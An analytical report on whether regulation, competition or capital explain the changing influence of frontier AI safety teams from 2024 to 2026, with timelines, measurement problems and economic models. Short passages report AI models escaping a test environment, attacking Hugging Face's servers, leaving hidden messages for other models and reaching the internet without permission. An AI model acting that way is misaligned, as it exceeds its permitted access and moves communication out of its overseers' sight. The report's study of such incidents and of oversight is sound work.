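# How far regulation, competition and capital explain the changing influence of AI safety teams, 2024–2026

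## What happened between 2024 and 2026, and which causes are in dispute?

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies employ safety staff, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's own models. Before a release, they test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users. They also help write the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

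Safety staff rarely make the final decision on a release, but they can have influence, meaning the power to change what the company does, for instance by obtaining computing power for their research, lengthening a round of tests or stopping a launch. Between 2024 and 2026, several frontier companies dissolved safety teams, shortened their tests or rewrote their safety commitments. From late 2024, the US federal government also moved away from AI safety requirements and towards competitiveness. This report tests the claim that the government's shift weakened safety staff.

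No federal rule ever gave safety staff a vote on releases, so the claim depends on a less direct mechanism, regulatory threat, meaning a company's expectation that weak safety practice will bring new rules, enforcement or liability. Suppose a safety team asks for three more weeks of testing before a launch. The delay has a definite cost, while its benefit is a smaller chance of an accident that may never happen. Delay makes commercial sense when the reduction in the accident's probability, multiplied by what the accident would cost the company, exceeds the cost of the delay. To take invented figures, if the tests cut the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point and the delay costs $20 million, the accident would have to cost the company more than $2 billion to justify the delay on financial grounds alone. Lawsuits, fines and a hostile new law all raise the cost of an accident,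 so an executive who expects them has a selfish reason to listen to the safety team. When that expectation fades, the same team with the same evidence has a weaker case. Rules already in force also help safety teams, because a manager who overrules the person responsible for a legally required report takes on a legal risk.

### The calendar for 2024 and 2025

Rules for frontier models came from Washington, from state capitals and from Brussels, and they did not all move in one direction.

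| Date | Event | Effect on frontier companies |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill to impose safety protocols on developers of the largest models | Looser |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election | Looser, in prospect |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's order on AI safety | Looser |
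| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill | State rules survive |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Looser |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for makers of general-purpose models begin to apply | Tighter |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models | Tighter |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Looser, if it succeeds |
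| 19 December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act | Tighter |

Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classes it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. Its main requirement for frontier companies was that they notify the Commerce Department of very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. It gave no official the power to block a release, so the revocation removed little binding law. If the revocation weakened safety staff, it did so mainly by changing what executives expected to come next, and those expectations may have shifted months earlier, since the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the repeal.

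Executives soon received further signals from the US government. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. A few months later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Action Plan included a section headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", although Kraus acknowledges that it also addressed some AI risks. Alongside it, Trump signed three orders on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and the export of American AI (Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

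Outside Washington, the law tightened. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 2027. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and set August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's power to fine them. Europe also moved in both directions. Kraus points out that in the first half of 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the AI Act's rollout.

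Trump tried to stop the states from regulating AI with a December 2025 order that set up a group of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Legisletter's *AI Regulation* tracks the dispute that followed in Congress, where some members introduced bills to void the order, while Representative Baumgartner proposed writing federal preemption, under which federal law overrides state law, into statute.

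"Deregulation" therefore describes only part of the change. By January 2026, a frontier company doing business in California and Europe had more binding safety duties than it had under Biden, and less reason to expect new ones from Washington. The federal retreat could have weakened safety staff on balance only if executives gave more weight to the reduced threat of federal legislation than to the state and European laws they already faced. That is possible, since a federal law could have a greater effect than a $1 million penalty, but the claim needs evidence.

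Company documents make it hard to argue that AI companies dropped formal safety policy once Washington lost interest. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, the first year of the new administration. It also found that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise found an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, at a time when the federal government was actively opposing state regulation. But the number of frameworks is weak evidence about safety teams' influence, because a company can publish a framework and then overrule the people who wrote it.

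### Washington returns to frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company called it too dangerous for public release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces a "remarkable shift" in AI policy to that announcement. Bullock writes that Trump officials had spent the previous months dismissing the national security risks of AI and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. The shift was not smooth, since Trump backed away from one proposed order, which Mythos had partly inspired, shortly before signing another on 2 June (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

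Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The benchmark covers only hacking, so safety staff who work on biological weapons or on models that escape control gained less from it.

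Lawyers doubted that the scheme was simply voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it voluntary in form but pointed to the institutions it created, and described it as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment. Officials completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, while noting that outsiders did not know which models it covered. That label is hard to reconcile with the text of the June order, but both can be right if companies believe that refusing a voluntary request would harm them. Regulatory threat consists of such beliefs. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how strong the belief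 was or what it rested on.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord that directly concerns safety staff. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its terms. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Companies are to run internal controls on their models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor then assesses the controls. An independent board committee hears from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models being tested accessed systems they should not have.

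The accord created no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, and Vance praised working with the companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The tone hardened a little in October, when a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the task force agreed dates with the signatories. Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal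 standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a first board review by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

On paper, this promise considerably strengthens safety staff, since a team that reports to an independent board committee can appeal to it against a product manager's decision. Companies that break the promise face no stated penalty, but the government might respond later. The signatories themselves accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

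### Congress in December 2026

No such law existed at the start of the year's last month. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act around the start of June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* highlights a clause in the draft that would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it would preempt state laws. On 23 July the pair introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

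Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, thought Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Trump's continued opposition to regulation as one reason.

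The proposals under discussion at the start of December were nevertheless tougher than those of the summer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the mildest, has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not put his name to it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models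 gain capabilities. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

In December 2026, frontier companies had more reason to expect federal rules than at any time since the 2024 election, particularly with Democrats about to take control of Congress, although the president could still veto them. Any study that treats 2025 and 2026 as a single period of federal deregulation will miss this change and so misjudge decisions that companies made in the second half of 2026.

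### The rival causes and the date they share

Four other developments could have weakened safety staff without any help from Washington.

- Competitive pressure, the expected loss of customers, staff or technical lead if a company moves more slowly than its rivals, grew as cheaper and faster competitors appeared, among them the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- Capital pressure, the demands that come with raising money, grew as companies took in record sums and prepared to list their shares.
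- OpenAI converted its business in October 2025 into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.
- Companies bid against one another for researchers, which could draw people out of safety work or make those who remained harder to ignore.

Competition and capital make a three-week delay more damaging to an AI company, whereas the federal retreat from regulation reduces the consequences the company would face for an accident. In both cases, outsiders see the safety team ask for more time and not get it.

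These causes are hard to separate by timing because all three changed almost at once around the most important date, 20 January 2025. That day, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones at a far lower price. At the White House the next day, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. If a company cut its safety tests in the spring of 2025, comparing its conduct before and after January would not show whether the revocation, the Chinese rival or the new capital was responsible. Changes made before the election, such as OpenAI's break-up of its Superalignment team in May 2024, are more informative because the federal retreat had not begun.

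The causes also affect one another. Kraus counts geopolitical competition and industry pressure among the reasons for the political turn, and recalls that an influential Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" after it set off record losses in Nvidia's shares. France is a clearer example, because it joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, when it had its own young AI company, Mistral, to protect. If competition both loosens regulation and makes companies hurry, it is a confounder, which means it could make looser regulation seem to cause the hurry even if it doesn't. The same problem arises in 2026 with Mythos, because a model that can break into computer systems gives a government reason to intervene and also gives safety staff a stronger argument inside the company. Any influence they regained that year could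 therefore be due as much to the model as to the US government.

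## How can the influence of safety staff be measured from outside?

An argument about why the influence of safety staff changed has to start by defining influence. In July and August 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems left, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its team for catastrophic risks, and the company delayed training new models on safety grounds. The departure and the closed team would suggest that influence fell that summer, but the delay would suggest that it rose. Someone who relied on departures and closed teams would have to explain why safety staff lost influence just after the White House had returned to frontier models in June, while someone who relied on delays might give the White House some of the credit.

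The influence of safety staff is hard to observe because it is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done if they had kept quiet. Outsiders have to rely on indirect measures. Seven are available, and most of the information about them comes from the companies or their former employees.

### Seven indicators and how they mislead

Safety researchers need computing power to test models and run experiments, and product teams cannot use the chips assigned to them. The share a company gives its safety researchers is thus a good measure of its priorities, but outsiders cannot check it. Companies announce allocations, and former employees sometimes report that the chips never came. Fortune reported this about OpenAI's Superalignment team, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. Announcements also tend to leave out the share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face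 incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises "significantly more" computing power for automated checks on its models' written reasoning but gives no figure. If a company triples its total computing power and doubles the amount it uses for safety, it can truthfully announce an increase even though safety's share could have fallen from 6% to 4%. It is also unclear what should count as safety work, since these checks also protect the company's own network, and executives might fund them whatever the safety staff thought.

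The time a company allows for safety tests shows how long safety staff can delay a launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut this time from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not very fair. The number of days is a poor measure if the tests have changed. The Decoder describes OpenAI's plan for automated tests that keep pace with frequent updates, backed by in-depth reviews. Automation could let a company run more tests in less time, though it probably helps less with the slow work of investigating an unexpected result. Any average testing time also depends on which launches are counted. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

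A delayed or cancelled release is the most direct evidence of influence that outsiders can see. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It restored limited access once it had built new tests and better monitoring. Outsiders know about this pause because OpenAI chose to describe it. No company publishes a list of the delays that its safety staff requested and did not get, so outsiders can't compare successful requests with failed ones. The public record also omits the faults that developers fix early because they expect the safety team to object, and a very influential team might seldom need to stop anything. Companies also postpone launches because of bugs, a shortage of chips or a rival's schedule, and can present these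 delays as caution.

Reporting lines determine which manager hears an objection first and can overrule it. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes how OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese in July 2026 and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. It was the second time in under two years that the company had put safety under a research lead. The news came from a staff memo seen by Wired, as this kind of information often does. However, an organisation chart is easy to misread, because a manager responsible for both research and safety can bring safety staff into a project at the start or set their objections aside when a deadline is near.

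Headcount measures capacity, and the best-known figure for OpenAI is one person's estimate. In Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that nearly half the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. His estimate covers only departures, and a team that replaces everyone who leaves does not shrink. Transfers can also mislead, because a team may disappear from the organisation chart while its members go on doing the same work. Journalists can confuse transfers with departures. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) refers to "staff cuts" at the team, but The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

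Publications give some idea of whether safety staff can report bad news. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, cited limits on publishing as one reason for resigning in October 2024. Fortune (2024) connected this with chief executive Sam Altman's earlier rebuke of Helen Toner, a board member, over a paper that implicitly criticised the company. But the number of publications can rise because of a safety failure, as when OpenAI published a long technical report in August 2026 because its models had broken into another company's servers. Companies can also have good reasons to publish less, since a detailed paper on how a model hacks a network may help hackers.

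Departures attract the most attention, partly because people who leave can speak more freely than those who stay. They are hard to interpret without knowing how many other people left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of safety teams among those who left that summer, but also the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. One of its sources called the executive departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. If a company is replacing managers everywhere, the loss of its safety managers is weaker evidence about safety in particular. It would be useful to compare the departure rate among safety staff with the rate among other researchers of similar seniority, but outsiders do not have those figures.

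### Authority, resources and effect

Safety staff have influence, in the sense used here, when a company's decision comes out differently because of them. Formal authority, which is the right to block a release, makes this more likely. So do resources, which are the people, chips and time that safety staff have for their work. A company can grant either without the other, and neither guarantees an effect on its decisions.

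OpenAI's written rules give safety staff an advisory role. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the executives' decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee may delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, rules out deployment when the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. But it describes the finding that a model has reached a danger threshold as a "holistic judgment" informed by test results, so the decision to deploy still depends heavily on whose judgment prevails.

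In April 2025, authority and resources for safety work at OpenAI moved in opposite directions. The company published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* that described the roles of the advisory group and the board committee in more detail, but did not name the advisory group's members. A reader of the document would have seen stronger governance. However, the head of the Preparedness team had stepped down about three weeks earlier without a company announcement, and testers reportedly had days to do their work, down from months. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

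Roughly the reverse happened in the summer of 2026. Safety staff lost several leaders and their separate place on the organisation chart, while monitoring received more computing power and the company delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The delays alone are not a sufficient measure of safety staff's influence, because executives who have just seen their own models attack another company need little persuading. A delay after a public accident is therefore weaker evidence of influence than a delay that safety staff obtained because of a test result alone.

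### The end of the Mission Alignment team

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. Altman had announced the team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge. Achiam then became "chief futurist", a post for studying how the world will change in response to AI, and left OpenAI in July.

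Whether the disbanding of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team belongs in a history of safety staff depends on what the team did, and press reports differ. A copy of TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, explains the team's purpose by quoting a job posting for the company's Alignment team, which researches how to make models follow human intent. It calls Achiam that team's former head. But Alignment and Mission Alignment were different groups, and Glaese was still head of alignment in July. The website Ftrain quotes a different opening of the same TechCrunch article, which describes the Mission Alignment team's job as communicating the company's mission to the public and its own employees. Data Phoenix gives a similar description and puts the team at six to seven people, but adds that it had to keep internal operations consistent with the mission.

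The second answer is better supported. If it is right, most of these people were not safety staff, because their main job was not to deal with the risks of OpenAI's models. A company could close such a team without losing any capacity for testing. It might still lose a check on its decisions, because colleagues whose job is to ask whether a decision fits the mission can be awkward to ignore, but no public evidence connects the team to a particular decision on a model.

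The confusion affected later accounts. Gizmodo wrote in July that Mission Alignment seemed to be the successor to Superalignment, a technical research team. In August, Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* counted Mission Alignment among the predecessors of the Preparedness team, while The Next Web left Mission Alignment out of its list of three safety structures OpenAI had dismantled. Anyone who builds a timeline from these articles will get a different trend depending on which one they use.

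### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team was much more central to safety work. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to assess catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the team originally evaluated models, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed its work and the board was at the top of the hierarchy.

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 18 August a spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web observed that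 this matched the Financial Times report, in which senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Engadget apologised for repeating it and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

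Both sides describe senior people in charge of separate subjects, with no head of Preparedness above them. They disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team, and perhaps about when the work was divided. Engadget's version implies that it was already divided by subject before July. An OpenAI spokesperson gave some support for this in April 2025, telling Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work. If that was accurate and remained so, part of the apparently sudden break in 2026 was more than a year old.

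Databases handle this kind of dispute poorly. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor with an AI-written summary, records the closure as a fact. The entry dates from 16 August, two days before the denial. A researcher who counts closed safety teams from such entries would include this one without learning that the company disputes the closure.

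One reason to see the change as a loss is an argument that critics made when earlier teams closed. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), they held that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety work and a role in decisions. A single head is also easy to hold to account afterwards and can compare risks across subjects. The Hugging Face incident shows why that comparison matters. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that a model was leaving messages for other models and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Specialists who report only on their own subject could easily miss such a connection again. The people who judge a model's risks also have a conflict of interest if they work in the team that wants to release it.

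OpenAI describes the change as integration. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Greg Brockman, the company's president, made a similar argument about Preparedness. They have a point, because a central team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished can do little but approve it or cause a costly delay. Chen told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which makes a late review even less useful. The Next Web adds that many security organisations have moved risk analysis closer to the engineers for this reason, and that warnings sent to a central office may stay in its files. OpenAI also still had a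 head of Preparedness when it failed to connect the warnings from May, so a central post was not enough to prevent that failure.

The loss of a single accountable head is well established in the public evidence, but the benefits of integration are still a forecast. If the forecast is right, safety staff should be changing training plans before a model is finished, including when no accident has forced the company to act. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold. But the company has not said who made that decision, and the *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development at that level. The slowdown may reflect the new structure, the old rule or the shock of July.

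Outsiders can find a smaller sign of influence in OpenAI's legal filings. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists the head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. Material changes must go to the board's committee, and OpenAI must publish its reasons for them within 30 days. If OpenAI permanently abolishes the post and treats this as a material change, it will have to publish its reasons.

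The table codes what the public record supports for each team, with "unknown" where outsiders have no reliable information.

| Indicator | Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Preparedness, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority over releases | None known, before or after | Advisory; no announced change |
| Share of computing power | Unknown | Unknown; more for monitoring across the company |
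| Time allowed for tests | Not applicable, since testing was not its reported job | Unknown |
| Releases delayed or stopped | None known | Next model slowed in August; the team's part in this unknown |
| Reporting lines | Members moved to other teams; new managers unknown | Subject leaders report to Jain; no separate head |
| Headcount | Team fell from six or seven to zero; no reported job losses | Unknown; no reported job losses |
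| Publications | Unknown | Unknown |
| Departures | Leader changed post, then left in July | Head gave up the post but stayed at OpenAI |

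## What do economic theory and other industries lead us to expect?

Outsiders have few reliable figures on the influence of AI safety teams, so it helps to work out in advance how regulation, competition and capital should each affect it. Economists have modelled AI races, voluntary restraint by companies hoping to avoid a law, and safety rules for companies that make or buy AI. Researchers have also measured how debt, earnings targets and competition affect safety in older industries, where the data are much better.

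### How the causes act on one another

An AI company stands to lose more from an accident when regulators threaten to act, and more from a delay when it faces strong competition. Capital has two opposing direct effects. It pays for safety researchers and the chips they use, but investors who expect fast growth make every missed launch date more damaging.

Each cause also affects the other two. Regulation can ease competitive pressure, because no company falls behind by running a test that the law requires of every company. It can also deter investors by reducing the profits they expect. Competition pushes governments towards looser rules, as in France's defence of Mistral, and forces companies to raise more money to match their rivals' data centres. That money pays for faster development, and some of it may pay for lobbying against regulation.

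Because of these links, studying the causes separately can mislead researchers in two ways. One is through a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. ChatGPT's success from late 2022 brought investors to OpenAI and also gave Google, Meta and others a reason to hurry. Suppose a researcher found that OpenAI's tests became shorter as its funding grew. Competition from these companies could have caused the change even if no investor had asked for a faster launch.

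The other trap is a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. Suppose the federal government drops a plan to require six weeks of tests. One company cuts its tests to two weeks, and a second follows to avoid losing customers. The second company's executives would truthfully blame competition, although the federal decision led to the first company's cut. A researcher who compared only companies under equal competitive pressure would miss the effect that works through competition, and might conclude that the federal decision had no effect.

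Statisticians normally adjust for a confounder but not for a mediator. Competition among AI companies is probably both, because it helped bring about the federal retreat, which may in turn have intensified it. If so, no single adjustment is correct, and a study's result will depend partly on whether it treats competition as a confounder or a mediator.

### Why the causes may have no separate shares

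Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the earlier example, the safety team's three extra weeks of testing would cost $20 million and cut the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If an accident would cost the company $3 billion, the tests are worth $30 million, so the company agrees to them. If the federal retreat lowers the expected cost of an accident to $2.2 billion, the tests are worth $22 million and the company still agrees. If a new rival instead raises the cost of the delay to $26 million, the company also agrees, because the tests are still worth $30 million. The company refuses only if both changes happen, because the tests would then cost $26 million and be worth $22 million.

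A simple equation can describe the same pattern over many launches:

I = 10 − aR − bC − kRC

Here I is the number of days of testing that safety staff can obtain before a typical launch. R is 1 if the federal retreat has happened and 0 if it has not, and C is 1 if competition is fierce and 0 if it is mild. The numbers a and b are the days lost to each cause on its own, and k is the further loss when both are present. With invented values of a = 1, b = 1 and k = 6, the equation gives these results:

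| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| No federal retreat | 10 days | 9 days |
| Federal retreat | 9 days | 2 days |

Safety staff lose eight days in all. If the federal retreat comes first, it removes one day and competition then removes seven, so the retreat seems responsible for an eighth of the loss, but if competition comes first, the retreat seems responsible for seven eighths. Undoing either cause at the end would restore seven days, and together those figures make 14, more than the total loss. Splitting the product term equally would attribute four days to each cause, but that split would be an accounting convention rather than a finding about the companies.

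The difficulty disappears when k is zero. If a = 3 and b = 5, the retreat then accounts for three of the eight lost days, whichever cause came first. Adding capital as a third cause increases the difficulty, because the equation then has to include three products of two causes and one product of all three.

The product term can also have the opposite sign. Suppose the federal retreat had cut the value of the tests to $18 million and the rival had raised the cost of delay to $32 million. Either change alone would have been enough for a refusal. Undoing only one would not bring the tests back, so someone who examined the causes one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

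It still makes sense to ask what would have happened to safety staff if Washington had not changed course, as long as the question specifies the level of competition. But estimating k requires observations of companies in all four cells of the table. The federal retreat and the release of DeepSeek's R1 came on the same day, so the months after January 2025 add observations only to the cell where both causes are present.

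### Races and rules that bind every racer

The best-known formal argument that competition harms AI safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

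If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, all n teams choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

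When the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. With enmity at 1, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% if they know their own skill, or everyone's. Frontier companies can test one another's released models, so they are closer to this more dangerous case. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception in which adding teams lowers the risk. When teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

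The model has no regulator, but its formulas show what one could do. If a law forced every team to choose complete safety, each would still win with probability 1/n, and the winner's AI would never cause a disaster. With two hostile teams that do not know their skill, each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. The law would remove a 50% risk of disaster with two teams and an 80% risk with five, so regulation reduces risk more when more teams compete. This is the interaction between regulation and competition in the equation above, derived here from the teams' incentives. The result depends on the law covering every serious competitor. An American law that left out Chinese companies would protect American safety teams only from domestic competitive pressure.

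The race model exaggerates the pressure on today's companies, which release new systems every few months and can survive coming second. It also treats each company as a single decision-maker, so it predicts how safe a company will be, not how much its safety staff can change. The prediction applies to the staff's influence only if executives cut safety by overruling them.

### Voluntary safety as a defence against law

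Companies can have a reason to restrain themselves even when no law exists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) extends the economic theory of regulation to cover this case. In its model, organising and entering politics is costly for consumers, so companies can prevent a law by voluntarily restraining themselves enough that campaigning for it is no longer worth the cost.

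A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the federal retreat could matter even if no binding rule is repealed. Suppose voters would gain 10 from a safety law but lose 6 in the effort of getting it passed. They will campaign for it unless companies voluntarily adopt measures worth just over 4, because the law would then add less than 6. If a hostile president raises the loss from campaigning to 9, measures worth just over 1 are enough to prevent a campaign, and companies can drop about three quarters of what they were doing.

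Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea with data on toxic chemical releases. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation, and found that it led companies to release less. The measure is indirect, since people who join such groups may also pressure polluters as customers or neighbours.

Voluntary measures seem to reduce the demand for law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments on voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict environmental rules when companies adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 comes close to full participation, at least among leading American developers. It gives safety staff new channels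 to company boards, and it could also persuade officials that a law is unnecessary. The theory predicts that these channels will last only as long as the companies think a law is possible.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A simple version of the theory predicts the opposite, that companies would cut back on voluntary measures, if the federal retreat had removed most of the threat of regulation. Companies may still have faced that threat from California and the EU. Or they may have kept the measures that officials and voters can see while cutting those that outsiders can't, such as computing power for safety research or time for tests. Both explanations fit the theory, so it is hard to refute with public documents alone.

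### Rules and competition along the supply chain

The effect of regulation also depends on which company it binds. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer who makes a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer raises the model's safety first, and the specialist may then raise it further. Each pays a constant times the square of its own improvement. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two share under a prior agreement. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both of them.

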